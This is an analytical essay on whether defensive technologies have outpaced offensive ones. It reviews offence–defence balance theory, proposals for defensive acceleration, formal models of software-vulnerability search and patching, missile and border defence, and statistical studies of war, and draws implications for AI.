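# Have defensive technologies outpaced offensive ones, and what does the record imply for AI?

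## What it means for defence to outpace offence

Defensive acceleration means deliberately speeding up the development and use of technologies that protect against attack. Some people who worry about advanced AI propose it as a safety policy. They reason that AI helps both sides in most conflicts. A system that finds software flaws can help people exploit them or fix them, and one that helps design a pathogen may also help design the vaccine. If defenders benefit more, or sooner, governments and philanthropists can reduce the danger by funding defensive work while the technology spreads. If attackers benefit more, the same funding reduces the danger much less, and the case for restricting or delaying the most capable systems becomes stronger.

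The long history of defences such as walls, vaccines and missile interceptors should help in choosing between these policies. But the claim that defence "outpaced" offence in some period can mean several things, and a single case can support the claim in one sense and refute it in another.

### The offence–defence balance

The concept comes from the study of war between states. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make its neighbours less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid a coast or cut off a colony. Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. He defined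 offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to protect one's own.

"Easier" here covers both cost and timing, which Jervis separated. Cost is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. Timing is about whether a state should strike first with the forces it already has or wait and absorb the blow.

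The relative cost of defence and offence mainly affects arms races. If fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of offence, a country can restore its safety by spending half of what its neighbour adds in arms. Any further responses get smaller, so the race dies down. The advantage of moving first mainly affects crises. In 1914 the armies of both alliances believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, which gave each a reason to move. The navies, which faced submarines, mines and coastal fortifications, did not see such an advantage and prepared to defend themselves.

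Most later writers kept cost and set timing aside. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio is better for the defender. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

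Scholars of the offence-defence balance do not treat a ratio of 1:1 as the dividing line between offence dominance and defence dominance. Van Evera (1998), writing on the causes of war, holds that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual. An era can be offence-dominant in this sense even if attackers did not usually win.

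The definition needs some loosening before it fits computer crime or disease. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, supply a general form. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and S the degree to which the attack succeeds. A contest success function then gives the success that the attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

This function gives two measures of the balance. The first fixes a level of success, S\*, and finds the smallest attacking investment that achieves it against a defensive investment of D. This gives the ratio D / min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}, which is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's, so a larger number means an easier attack. The second fixes the ratio of the two budgets and measures how well the attacker does. Both measures may change with the size of the budgets. An attacker who can beat a $1 million defence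 with $3 million may not be able to beat a $2 million defence with $6 million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also point out that an offence-defence balance is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The balance for seizing a province and the balance for breaking into a bank's computers can move in opposite directions in the same decade.

### Four measures that can disagree

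Cost ratios are hard to observe because attackers seldom publish their budgets. People therefore tend to measure something else, such as the share of attacks that succeed or the total damage done, and treat it as the balance between offence and defence. An invented example shows how much these figures can differ. Suppose that criminals spend a combined $10 million a year attacking a country's firms, and that the firms spend $10 million a year on defence.

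| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of each attempt | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Attackers' cost per success | $100,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Total loss | $100 million | $250 million | $75 million |

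Defence improved in Year 2 by success rate, since an attack was half as likely to work, but it got worse by cost ratio. For 100 successful attacks, the criminals had to spend a dollar for every dollar the firms spent in Year 1, and only forty cents in Year 2. Total harm also rose to two and a half times its Year 1 level. In Year 3 the firms bought better backups out of the same budget, so each break-in did less harm. Total harm fell below its Year 1 level, although attacking was still as cheap as in Year 2.

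Speed of improvement is a different quantity, because it measures change rather than level. Between Years 1 and 2, the firms halved the success rate while the criminals cut the price of an attempt to a fifth of what it had been, so offence outpaced defence. Another defender might be in a much worse position, where ten cents spent on attack is enough to beat a dollar spent on defence. If a year of work raises that figure to twenty cents, defence has outpaced offence, but the attackers still have a large advantage.

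People probably care most about total harm, but it is a poor guide to the balance between offence and defence. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to an author who was reassured by long-run rates of death in war, gives several reasons. Where defence is strong, wars may last longer and kill more people, as the First World War did. Weapons can also become more destructive without making conquest easier. And a long-run average can hide a short period in which one side was able to destroy the other before the balance recovered.

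Harm can rise for systematic reasons even as the balance shifts towards defence. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small, cheap force is enough to deter attack. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and limited. The states do worst between these extremes, where only heavy armament deters attack. If the model is right, a shift towards defence that stops halfway can leave both states worse off than no shift. The model covers only two states, and it is unclear how much of it applies to criminals or terrorists, whom a defender may be unable to deter.

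### A technology that favours attack, and an attacker who has mastered it first

When an attacker with a new technology wins easily, observers also tend to conclude that the technology favours attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) that this inference is often mistaken.

His example is the tank. The conventional view is that tanks gave offence the advantage in the 1930s and that few military leaders outside Germany noticed. Tanks also dominated the forces on the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s, yet the conventional view is that defence had the advantage there, even leaving nuclear weapons aside. Both views can be true if the difference was in who understood the weapon. If every army in the 1930s had used tanks as well as the Germans did, tanks might have favoured the defender then too.

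For Fearon, a technology favours offence if it increases the difference between what a state can expect from attacking and what it can expect from defending against an attack. Judging the tank therefore requires comparing how well Germany did by attacking with how well it would have done, with the same tanks and doctrine, if someone had attacked it. If it would have done just as well, tanks changed the balance of power between Germany and its neighbours, but may have changed the offence–defence balance little or not at all.

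Looking at the weapons and doctrines each side actually has helps predict what will happen next year, while assuming that each side makes the best use of a technology helps isolate the effect of the technology itself. The difference matters for AI because a powerful tool will seem, for a while, to favour whichever side gets it first. An early run of successful AI-assisted attacks might mean that AI favours attackers, or only that the victims had not yet adopted it. The same caution applies to early successes by defenders with privileged access. Defensive acceleration could therefore work either by making defence permanently cheaper or by giving defenders a head start that lasts until attackers catch up.

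### The proposal

In *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could end or permanently cripple humanity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He recommended this approach because he doubted that bans would hold. Somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, he argued, and for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal, but people can still influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology, his approach meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. For tiny self-replicating machines, a common worry at the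 time, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers had the means of attack.

The premise about bans is disputable. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) compares a ban to a front-door lock, which is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He adds that public opposition, without an outright ban, seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to pursue.

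In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned Bostrom's few paragraphs into a proposal for research funders and regulators. They model it on climate policy, in which governments have promoted low-emission technologies ahead of the market. They distinguish defensive technologies, which protect against an outside danger, from safety technologies, which make the dangerous thing itself less dangerous, and from substitutes, which do the same job at lower risk. The proposal works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument under a new name.

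Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a more political version in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay responding to a manifesto of similar title by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shared the enthusiasm for technology but thought AI warranted unique care. He called his position d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he summarised it as building technologies that "shift the offense/defense balance toward defense" without handing more power to central authorities. The programme covers biological, physical and computer security, and defence against manipulation and false information.

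Buterin argues for combining defence, decentralisation and acceleration by considering what happens when one is missing. If technology is decentralised but does not favour defence, attack is easy, and either catastrophe strikes or someone poses as a protector and stays in charge. Without decentralisation, the authority that is supposed to provide safety can itself become the danger. A society that gives up on acceleration loses a lot of growth and falls behind anyone who cheats.

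Buterin also thinks that easy defence and free government go together. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, he contrasted trading islands, which can afford to be open, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. This claim is separate from the one about safety. A secretive state laboratory could save many lives by speeding up a vaccine, which would be successful defensive acceleration but a poor example of d/acc.

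Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and Buterin's first essay focused on the second. The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said that protective technologies might need fifty years while powerful AI was perhaps three years away, so someone would also have to slow the dangerous ones. Buterin largely accepted this, and his second essay adds proposals on legal liability and on a capacity to pause large-scale computing.

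### Dual use

All these versions assume that one can tell which technologies are protective. A great many tools and findings are dual-use, meaning that they serve attackers as well as defenders. Nielsen lists cases on which well-informed people disagree, often with each side thinking the answer obvious. A country behind a good missile shield has less to fear from retaliation and so may be readier to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is a capacity for mass destruction, but its purpose is to prevent nuclear war. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who immunises his own side, releases the disease and withholds the vaccine from everyone else, though Nielsen thinks that vaccines on the whole clearly reduce risk.

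Which technologies people consider protective also depends on what they fear at the time. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it would shorten the dangerous period before defences against self-replicating machines were ready. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now, and points out that the argument fails if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders. He doubts that the category of protective technologies is defined well enough to guide long-term funding, and proposes that independent evaluators keep re-examining what belongs in it.

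That seems too pessimistic for technologies already in use, where we can see who benefits, and Nielsen himself grants that flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering are clear cases. For dual-use tools, the case for defensive acceleration depends on who gains more from them, and how soon. Bostrom called developments that help both sides equally "neutral" for security, but they are neutral only in the ratio between the costs of attack and defence. A tool that halves everyone's costs leaves that ratio unchanged, but total harm can still rise if more people can afford to attack.

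### Testing the proposal against cases

A historical case supports defensive acceleration only if somebody deliberately accelerated a defence, harm was lower than it would otherwise have been, and the gain lasted after attackers responded.

Requiring deliberate action excludes many reassuring historical cases. If attacks became rarer because attackers lost interest, or because a commercial product happened to be hard to break, the world became safer, but nobody learned whether a policy can achieve the same result.

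The comparison with what would otherwise have happened is harder to make, and before-and-after figures can mislead in both directions. In the table above, losses rose from $100 million to $250 million in the year when the firms halved the success rate. At the old success rate, the same 5,000 attempts would have cost them $500 million. The defence saved the firms $250 million, but most people would have concluded from the raw totals that it had failed.

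Attackers also change their methods in response to a new defence, which is called counter-adaptation. Between the wars France built the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of its eastern border, but did not extend it along the border with Belgium. The German plan of 1940, as Garfinkel and Dafoe recount, took critical advantage of that gap. An assessment of how well the line protected only the stretch it covered would leave out the invasion.

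## Formal models of attack and defence

The case for defensive acceleration depends partly on what happens when attackers and defenders grow stronger together, through a shared tool or rising wealth. Garfinkel and Dafoe study this with two small models, one of software and one of ground invasion. In both, equal growth first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

### Searching for software flaws

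Suppose a piece of software contains N flaws. An attacker and a defender both search for them, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none remain. The defender fixes every flaw he finds, so the attacker benefits only from those the defender has missed. These are zero-day vulnerabilities, which an attacker knows about and the maintainer does not.

An attacker who spends A units finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger than N. The defender likewise finds D flaws, up to N. If the two search independently, the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw is the number he has not found, divided by N. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

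E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

In an example with ten flaws, the attacker and defender put equal effort into finding them. With one unit of effort each, the attacker finds one flaw and the defender has missed it with probability 0.9, so the expected number of zero-days (flaws only the attacker has found) is 0.9. With five units each, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender is expected to have missed half of them, which gives 2.5. With nine units each, the attacker finds nine, but the defender has missed each with a probability of only 0.1, so the expected number falls back to 0.9. With ten units each, it is zero because the defender has found every flaw.

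Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag in security, gives two reasons for it. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, so he has the advantage when both sides have searched little. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who keeps searching eventually finds them all.

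The cost of an attack follows the same curve, and is lowest relative to the defender's spending when that spending is in the middle of the range. To find one zero-day on average, an attacker must spend about 1.1 units if the defender spends one, 2 units if the defender spends five, and 10 units if the defender spends nine.

If the attacker's effort stays the same, more defence always reduces the number of zero-days, even at low levels of spending, until the defender has found everything. When both sides spend one unit, a little more defence removes zero-days at a rate of 0.1 per unit, while a little more attack adds them at a rate of 0.9. When both spend nine, those rates are reversed. Defensive acceleration therefore helps most in this model when attackers are already searching hard.

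The defensive phase also depends on the defender keeping pace with the attacker. If the attacker goes from one unit to ten while the defender stays at one, the attacker can expect nine zero-days.

### Breaking through a border

In the invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of several points along a border, and the defender does not know which. The attacker's success is the size of the force that gets through. Defenders fight from behind cover, so the attacker needs a larger force than the defender at the point of attack. Crowding limits how many troops either side can usefully put in one place. Under these rules, the defender does best by spreading his forces evenly, and the attacker does best by filling as many points as he can to that limit.

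Suppose a defender spreads its troops evenly across ten points, each side can fit at most one unit of troops at a point, and an attacker needs more than a two-to-one advantage to break through. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where the defender has 0.1 units. The defenders destroy twice their own number, and 0.8 units get through. With three units each, the attacker sends one unit to each of three points, where the defender has 0.3 units, so 0.4 units get through at each point, or 1.2 in all. With five units each, the defender has 0.5 units at every point, which is just enough to stop the most that the attacker can send there.

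The attacker gains at first by concentrating on thinly defended places, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. The later decline comes from saturation, when the defender has covered nearly the whole attack surface (all the points at which someone could attack). Here the defender needed only half the maximum force at each point, because his troops had the advantage wherever they fought.

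Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies ran a long deception campaign that forced the German army to guard many possible landing sites, and then attacked five beaches with far larger forces than the defenders had there. They were also close to the crowding limit, and Sword Beach in particular was congested. Germany might have defended every plausible site comfortably if both armies had been much larger, and the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve anything if both had been much smaller. This reading is plausible, but it concerns a single battle and can't be tested with armies of other sizes. A model that Stephen Biddle and colleagues built in 1991 provides better support. It has several dozen parameters and predicts the same rise and fall in an attacker's ability to take territory.

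### Missiles, drones and forgeries

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can get well ahead of the defender at one point or more.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

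Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles, and they borrow a standard formula for the expected number of hits:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. Suppose P is 80%, Q is 100%, and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. Then 4% of the missiles get through, so expected hits rise from 0.4 with ten missiles to 4 with a hundred, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. To keep expected hits at 0.4, it would have to fire an average of between three and four interceptors at each of the hundred missiles, so its stock would have to grow faster than the attacker's.

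Saturation would require a wall of interceptors across every path to the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another, and a ship can carry only so many. They conclude that larger numbers on both sides favour the attacker throughout. (Real interception rates and prices are a separate matter.)

A swarm of defending drones might do better. Drones can hover in one region, coordinate their movements and stop several attackers one after another, so they might fill the airspace around a target in a way that missiles cannot. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. The argument also depends on drones being the main defence against other drones, rather than guns, for example.

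For some attacks it is hard to say what full coverage would mean. In an unfinished draft, the economist Cunningham (2025) considers a forger and an examiner who both have a tool for detecting fakes. A better tool helps the examiner if it reveals the quality of the item itself, but it can help the forger if the examiner can judge only by appearance, because the forger can use it to perfect the forgery before sending it. Deceptive emails and faked historical documents are closer to the second case, where more investment on both sides may never lead to a defensive phase.

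### Overlapping discoveries

In the software model, AI mainly adds effort. A tool that finds flaws ten times as fast is equivalent to having ten times the staff, and if both sides have it, both move along the curve together. But AI may also change the curve, because the formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, and people who use similar automated tools may find many of the same ones.

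More overlap between the flaws the two sides find helps the defender. With ten flaws and five units of effort per side, independent search gives the attacker 2.5 zero-days on average. The attacker gets none if both sides find the same five flaws, and five if they search in completely different places.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that the overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find was so low that defenders gained little by looking for them. The model gives a similar result when each side has found only a tenth of the flaws, because the attacker probably hasn't found the ones the defender fixes. Researchers have tried to measure how often two parties find the same flaw, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the evidence then available supported Rescorla but was inconclusive. They call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, because greater effort may help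 attackers while greater overlap helps defenders.

The benefit of overlap also depends on timing, which the formula leaves out. If an attacker finds a flaw in March and the defender finds it in June, the attacker has had three months to use it.

### Newly written flaws

Programmers are always adding code, so the stock of flaws keeps changing. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders would gain a decisive advantage if tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear. In two models from 2026, new flaws join a queue and wait for someone to fix them.

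Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, suppose that AI quadruples the rates at which flaws arrive, are exploited and are repaired. The typical backlog stays the same and each flaw is as likely as before to be exploited, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because flaws arrive four times as often. If only the attackers' side speeds up, exploits rise more than sixfold.

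*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that, while a flaw remains open, each active attacker draws in others before exploiting the flaw and leaving. The expected number of exploits per flaw then stays finite only if the attacking population grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the defenders' spare patching capacity (how fast they can patch, minus how fast new flaws arrive).

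In one example, the expected number of exploits per flaw is 34. Doubling the AI capabilities of both sides makes that number infinite because attackers then multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, even though patching is now easily fast enough.

This result depends heavily on what AI is assumed to speed up. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which each one finishes and leaves, so the growth of the attacking population more than triples. They also hold the arrival rate of new flaws fixed. Changing these assumptions one at a time in the same formula gives very different answers.

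| What doubles | Growth of attacking population | Discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Arrival of attackers, discovery and patching | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Infinite |
| The same, plus the speed at which each attacker exploits and leaves | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| All of these, plus the arrival of new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

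"Both sides get twice as good" can therefore mean a catastrophe, a large improvement, or the same harm per flaw with twice as many flaws. The infinite figure is also partly an artefact of rare flaws that stay open for a very long time while attackers multiply without limit. The real supply of attackers is finite. In a second version of the model, attackers' interest in a flaw fades with time, and the average stays finite.

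A more robust lesson is that the slower of the two defensive processes, discovery and patching, limits the defence. Cosandal and colleagues prove that a defender with a fixed budget to divide between the two does best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity. Spending on AI that finds flaws does much less good if nobody has time to fix them.

### Incomplete patching

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that the defender fixes every flaw he finds. Suppose instead that he fixes only a share p. At equal effort x, with x no greater than N, the defender finds x flaws and fixes px of them. The chance that a given flaw remains open is then 1 − px/N. The attacker has found x flaws, so the number he can use is

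x(1 − px/N)

(These are usable flaws rather than zero-days, because the defender knows about some of them.) The expression rises until x reaches N/(2p) and then falls. But x cannot usefully exceed N, because by then both sides have found every flaw, so the peak comes before that point only if p is greater than one half. If the defender fixes half or fewer of the flaws he finds, there is no defensive phase, and more search on both sides helps the attacker until both have found every flaw.

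With ten flaws, the attacker's usable flaws are:

| Effort by each side | All fixed | 80% fixed | 50% fixed | 25% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.95 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The repair rate hardly matters at one unit each, because the defender has found so little to repair, but it decides the outcome at ten units each. As better search tools make flaws easier to find, repair therefore becomes more important, and a repair rate that was once tolerable may become dangerous.

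It may be too generous to assume that maintainers fix a constant share of the flaws they learn about. Their time is limited, so they may be able to fix only a certain number, however many they learn about. If they can fix at most six flaws out of ten, there are 2.4 usable flaws when each side spends six units, and this rises to 4 when each side spends ten. Patch counts from 2026 suggest that repair limits are a practical concern. Cunningham reaches a similar conclusion about defenders who cannot plug holes and must watch them instead. In that case, better search on both sides helps the attacker because the defender's attention is limited.

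Long delays are also common. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects from December 2016 to May 2024. Very long repair times were much more frequent than they would be if every open flaw had the same chance of repair each week.

Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that attackers can study a published patch to learn what it fixes, then attack users who have not installed it. In the table, an unfixed flaw helps the attacker only if he has found it himself. With five units on each side and a 50% repair rate, he has 3.75 usable flaws, which rises to 5 if he also learns of every flaw the defender has found but not fixed. Chauvin still expects AI to favour defence in the long run, after a rough transition. The model supports that expectation only for systems whose owners install most of the fixes.

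### Offensive AI that wears down defensive AI

A patch fixes a flaw for good, but attackers can learn to evade an intrusion detection system. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this kind of counter-adaptation. In the model, offensive AI makes attacks more potent whatever the defender does, and it also reduces the value of the defensive AI already in place. Bono calls the second effect the adversarial discount. Defenders can reduce it by attacking their own systems first, but Bono doubts that they can eliminate it, because they have to turn each discovery into a change that does not disrupt the business.

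The model's main measure is an "arms race ratio", R. It compares how much one more unit of offensive AI raises the chance of a breach with how much one more unit of defensive AI lowers it. A ratio below 1 favours the defender at the margin. Before either side has invested, the ratio is

R = αN^ρ / [δs(1 + γ(N − 1))]

The numerator contains the potency of offensive AI (α) and the number of surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, that an attacker can try (N). The exponent ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how thinly the defender's attention spreads as the number of surfaces grows. The denominator contains the effectiveness of defensive AI (δ), the breadth of the warning signals it receives (s), and how much a warning on one surface helps detection on the others (γ).

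Suppose a firm with one surface has an R of 0.5 and grows to ten surfaces with the same team of analysts, so that ρ is 1. R rises to 5 if each surface relies on its own warnings, but stays at 0.5 if each surface's warnings are shared with all the others. The break-even point is a γ of about 0.44. In this model, sharing warnings between surfaces can matter more than buying a better detector.

The ratio R also gets worse for the defender as he invests. Suppose that R starts at 0.5 on a single surface, with δs equal to 1, and that a small amount of offensive AI erodes defensive AI at a rate of 50% per unit. After the defender invests one unit, R is 1.5. Half of that increase comes from erosion, which has no effect until the defender has some defensive AI to erode. The other half comes from diminishing returns to defence, which would occur even if the attacker did not adapt.

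A defender may still have reason to invest when the ratio R is above 1, because more defence lowers the chance of a breach at any given level of attack. R describes the next unit of investment, and the outcome also depends on what each side pays and what it stands to gain.

Bono's result on timing is more troubling for defensive acceleration. If the contest has a single equilibrium, the two sides reach it from any starting position, so a defender who invests early suffers fewer breaches along the way but ends up in the same place as one who invests late. In this model, a head start alone therefore gives only temporary safety, though that could matter a great deal if the transition is the dangerous part. A lasting gain requires changing the conditions of the contest, for example through fewer attack surfaces or better-connected warnings.

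Bono also argues that firms will spend too much on private defence, which partly sends attackers to someone else, and too little on sharing warnings, which helps everyone. He does not derive this from the model, but it is a reasonable argument about incentives. It suggests that public money would do more good if spent on shared detection than on helping one firm outspend its neighbours.

### When a partial shift towards defence makes things worse

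Between states, a change in the balance also affects whether they fight and how heavily they arm. Bressler and colleagues, who find that two states can fare worse under an intermediate offensive advantage than under an extreme one, use a number m for the attacker's advantage. If the attacker has arms a₁ and the defender a₂, the attacker wins with probability

m·a₁ / (m·a₁ + a₂)

When m is 1, equal forces have equal chances. When m is 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance.

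While peace lasts, a higher m makes both states poorer, because each needs a larger force to deter the other. Beyond some point, no affordable force is enough to deter an attack, and war follows. Once attackers have the advantage, further increases in m make war cheaper.

States arm less, because striking first matters more than having a slightly bigger army. With equal forces, a 1% increase in a state's arms raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points when m is 1, but by only 0.09 points when m is 9. Wars also get shorter. In the model, a war is a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1), so the expected number of operations falls from 4 when m is 1/3 to 2 when m is 1 and 4/3 when m is 3.

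Bressler and colleagues see the same contrast in Napoleon's campaigns. In 1806 he invaded Prussia with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was larger, poorer and harder to live off, which favoured the defender. He spent months assembling 685,000 men to invade it in 1812, and most died, deserted or were captured. The example fits the model, but Bressler and colleagues chose it for that purpose.

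The warning about partial shifts applies when attackers start with a large advantage. If defence already deters attack, any further shift towards defence saves money.

Several features of the model limit this warning. Extreme offensive advantage looks tolerable partly because the winner eliminates the loser and then no longer needs an army, but this outcome is still bad for the loser. The result also disappears if war is so destructive that even certain victory is not worth it, as may be true between states that can each retaliate with nuclear weapons. Leaders also often misjudge the balance. Bressler and colleagues list invasions that were expected to be quick but became wars of attrition, including those of Serbia in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1941.

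### Which side of the peak?

These models identify mechanisms and thresholds, such as the need to fix more than half of the flaws that defenders find. They don't show where present-day software, or any other real attack surface, falls on the curves. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days when each side spends one unit of effort and also when each spends nine. One more unit on each side raises the figure to 1.6 in the first case and lowers it to zero in the second, so the number of zero-days alone doesn't show whether further effort by both sides would help the attacker or the defender.

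If the two sides search independently, the defender has already found a tenth of the attacker's flaws in the first case and nine tenths in the second. High overlap could therefore mean that saturation is near. But it could also mean that everyone is using the same tools and missing the same flaws, so it would also help to know whether defenders are finding fewer new flaws for the same effort.

Yun and colleagues' queue model closely reproduces the size of the backlog in their open-source projects when they divide the period into segments and fit each one separately. This fit supports the model's account of repair but leaves its account of attack largely untested, because the data record when people reported and fixed flaws, not when attackers found or used them.

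The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and says this depends partly on choices about access to AI models, research funding and deployment standards. In the formal models, these choices affect how much each side invests, how much their discoveries overlap and how many flaws remain unfixed.

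## Statistical studies of war and military technology

To learn how the balance between offense and defense has behaved in practice, political scientists have mostly studied wars between states, which historians have recorded for centuries. Their main question was whether war is more common when attack is easy, but they have never agreed on how to determine when attack was easy.

### Disagreements over which eras favoured attack

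In 1984 Jack Levy, who compiled a standard data set on wars between great powers, reviewed how earlier writers had classified eight centuries of military history. He judged the concept of an offence–defence balance too vague to use.

Railways show how hard it can be to classify a technology as offensive or defensive. According to Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict*, theorists have generally agreed that mobility favours attack and firepower favours defence. Railways made armies more mobile, and the historian Evan Luard, whom Fearon cites, partly credits them for the short, decisive European wars of the later nineteenth century. But Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, says that railways strengthened defence. Defenders could rush troops to a threatened point by rail and tear up the track as they retreated, and invaders' trains often did not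 fit the foreign gauge.

Fearon and Van Evera also disagree about the decades after Napoleon, whose mass armies had made conquest easier. Conservative governments then went back to small armies, and Van Evera thinks this restored the defender's advantage. Fearon thinks it favored the attacker, because rulers still knew how to raise a mass army, and the smaller everyone's forces were, the more a ruler could gain by raising one first.

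Military historians routinely describe the period from 1648 to 1789 as favouring defence, and they treat Napoleon's own campaigns as a revival of attack. There is much more dispute about the years from 1815 to 1914, which matter most for the theory because Europe was unusually peaceful for much of that time.

### Judging the balance by how wars were fought

Fearon doubts that anyone can work out the overall balance between attack and defence from a list of weapons. Several innovations usually arrive together, the same one may favour attack for one state and defence for its neighbour, and the effect of each depends on how armies use it. He instead looks at the wars themselves, and infers that defence was strong if they were long contests of attrition with few decisive battles, and that attack was strong if they were short and settled by a battle or two.

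Levy noted that an offense-defense balance inferred from the success of attackers cannot then explain why they succeeded, although it can still be used to predict how often wars break out. Fearon uses it for that purpose, comparing two periods in Levy's data.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 | 18 |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 | 4 |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
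| Average great-power battle deaths per war | 152,070 | 38,620 |
| Average battle deaths per country per year of fighting | 5,951 | 34,207 |

Defence was stronger in the earlier period by this test, and Fearon finds good reasons for it. Engineers such as Vauban, who served Louis XIV, had learned to build fortresses that more than offset the improvements in artillery. An invader who marched past a fortress left his supply lines exposed. He could not send his soldiers, many of them mercenaries or pressed men, to forage without guards because they would desert. Frederick the Great thought that the most a prince could expect from a run of victories was a small frontier town or some territory that would not repay its cost.

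Yet great powers fought each other about three and a half times as often in that period as in the nineteenth century. If easy conquest were a powerful cause of war, the nineteenth century should have been more violent.

Fearon's explanation is that a decisive war is a bigger gamble. Suppose that two states divide a region between them and that each values a share x of the territory at √x, so it minds losing its last province more than it would enjoy gaining an extra one. Where attack is strong, a war leaves one state with everything and the other with nothing, at equal odds. Fighting is then worth

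½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5

which is also the value of holding a quarter of the region for certain. Where defence is strong, suppose that total victory, total defeat and an even split are equally likely. Fighting is then worth

⅓√1 + ⅓√0.5 + ⅓√0 ≈ 0.57

which is the value of holding 32% for certain.

On average, a state ends up with half the region whether war is all or nothing or can end in stalemate. When war is all or nothing, both states prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than 25% of the region. The possibility of stalemate raises that minimum to 32%. This leaves fewer settlements that both would accept, so Fearon expects negotiations to fail more often.

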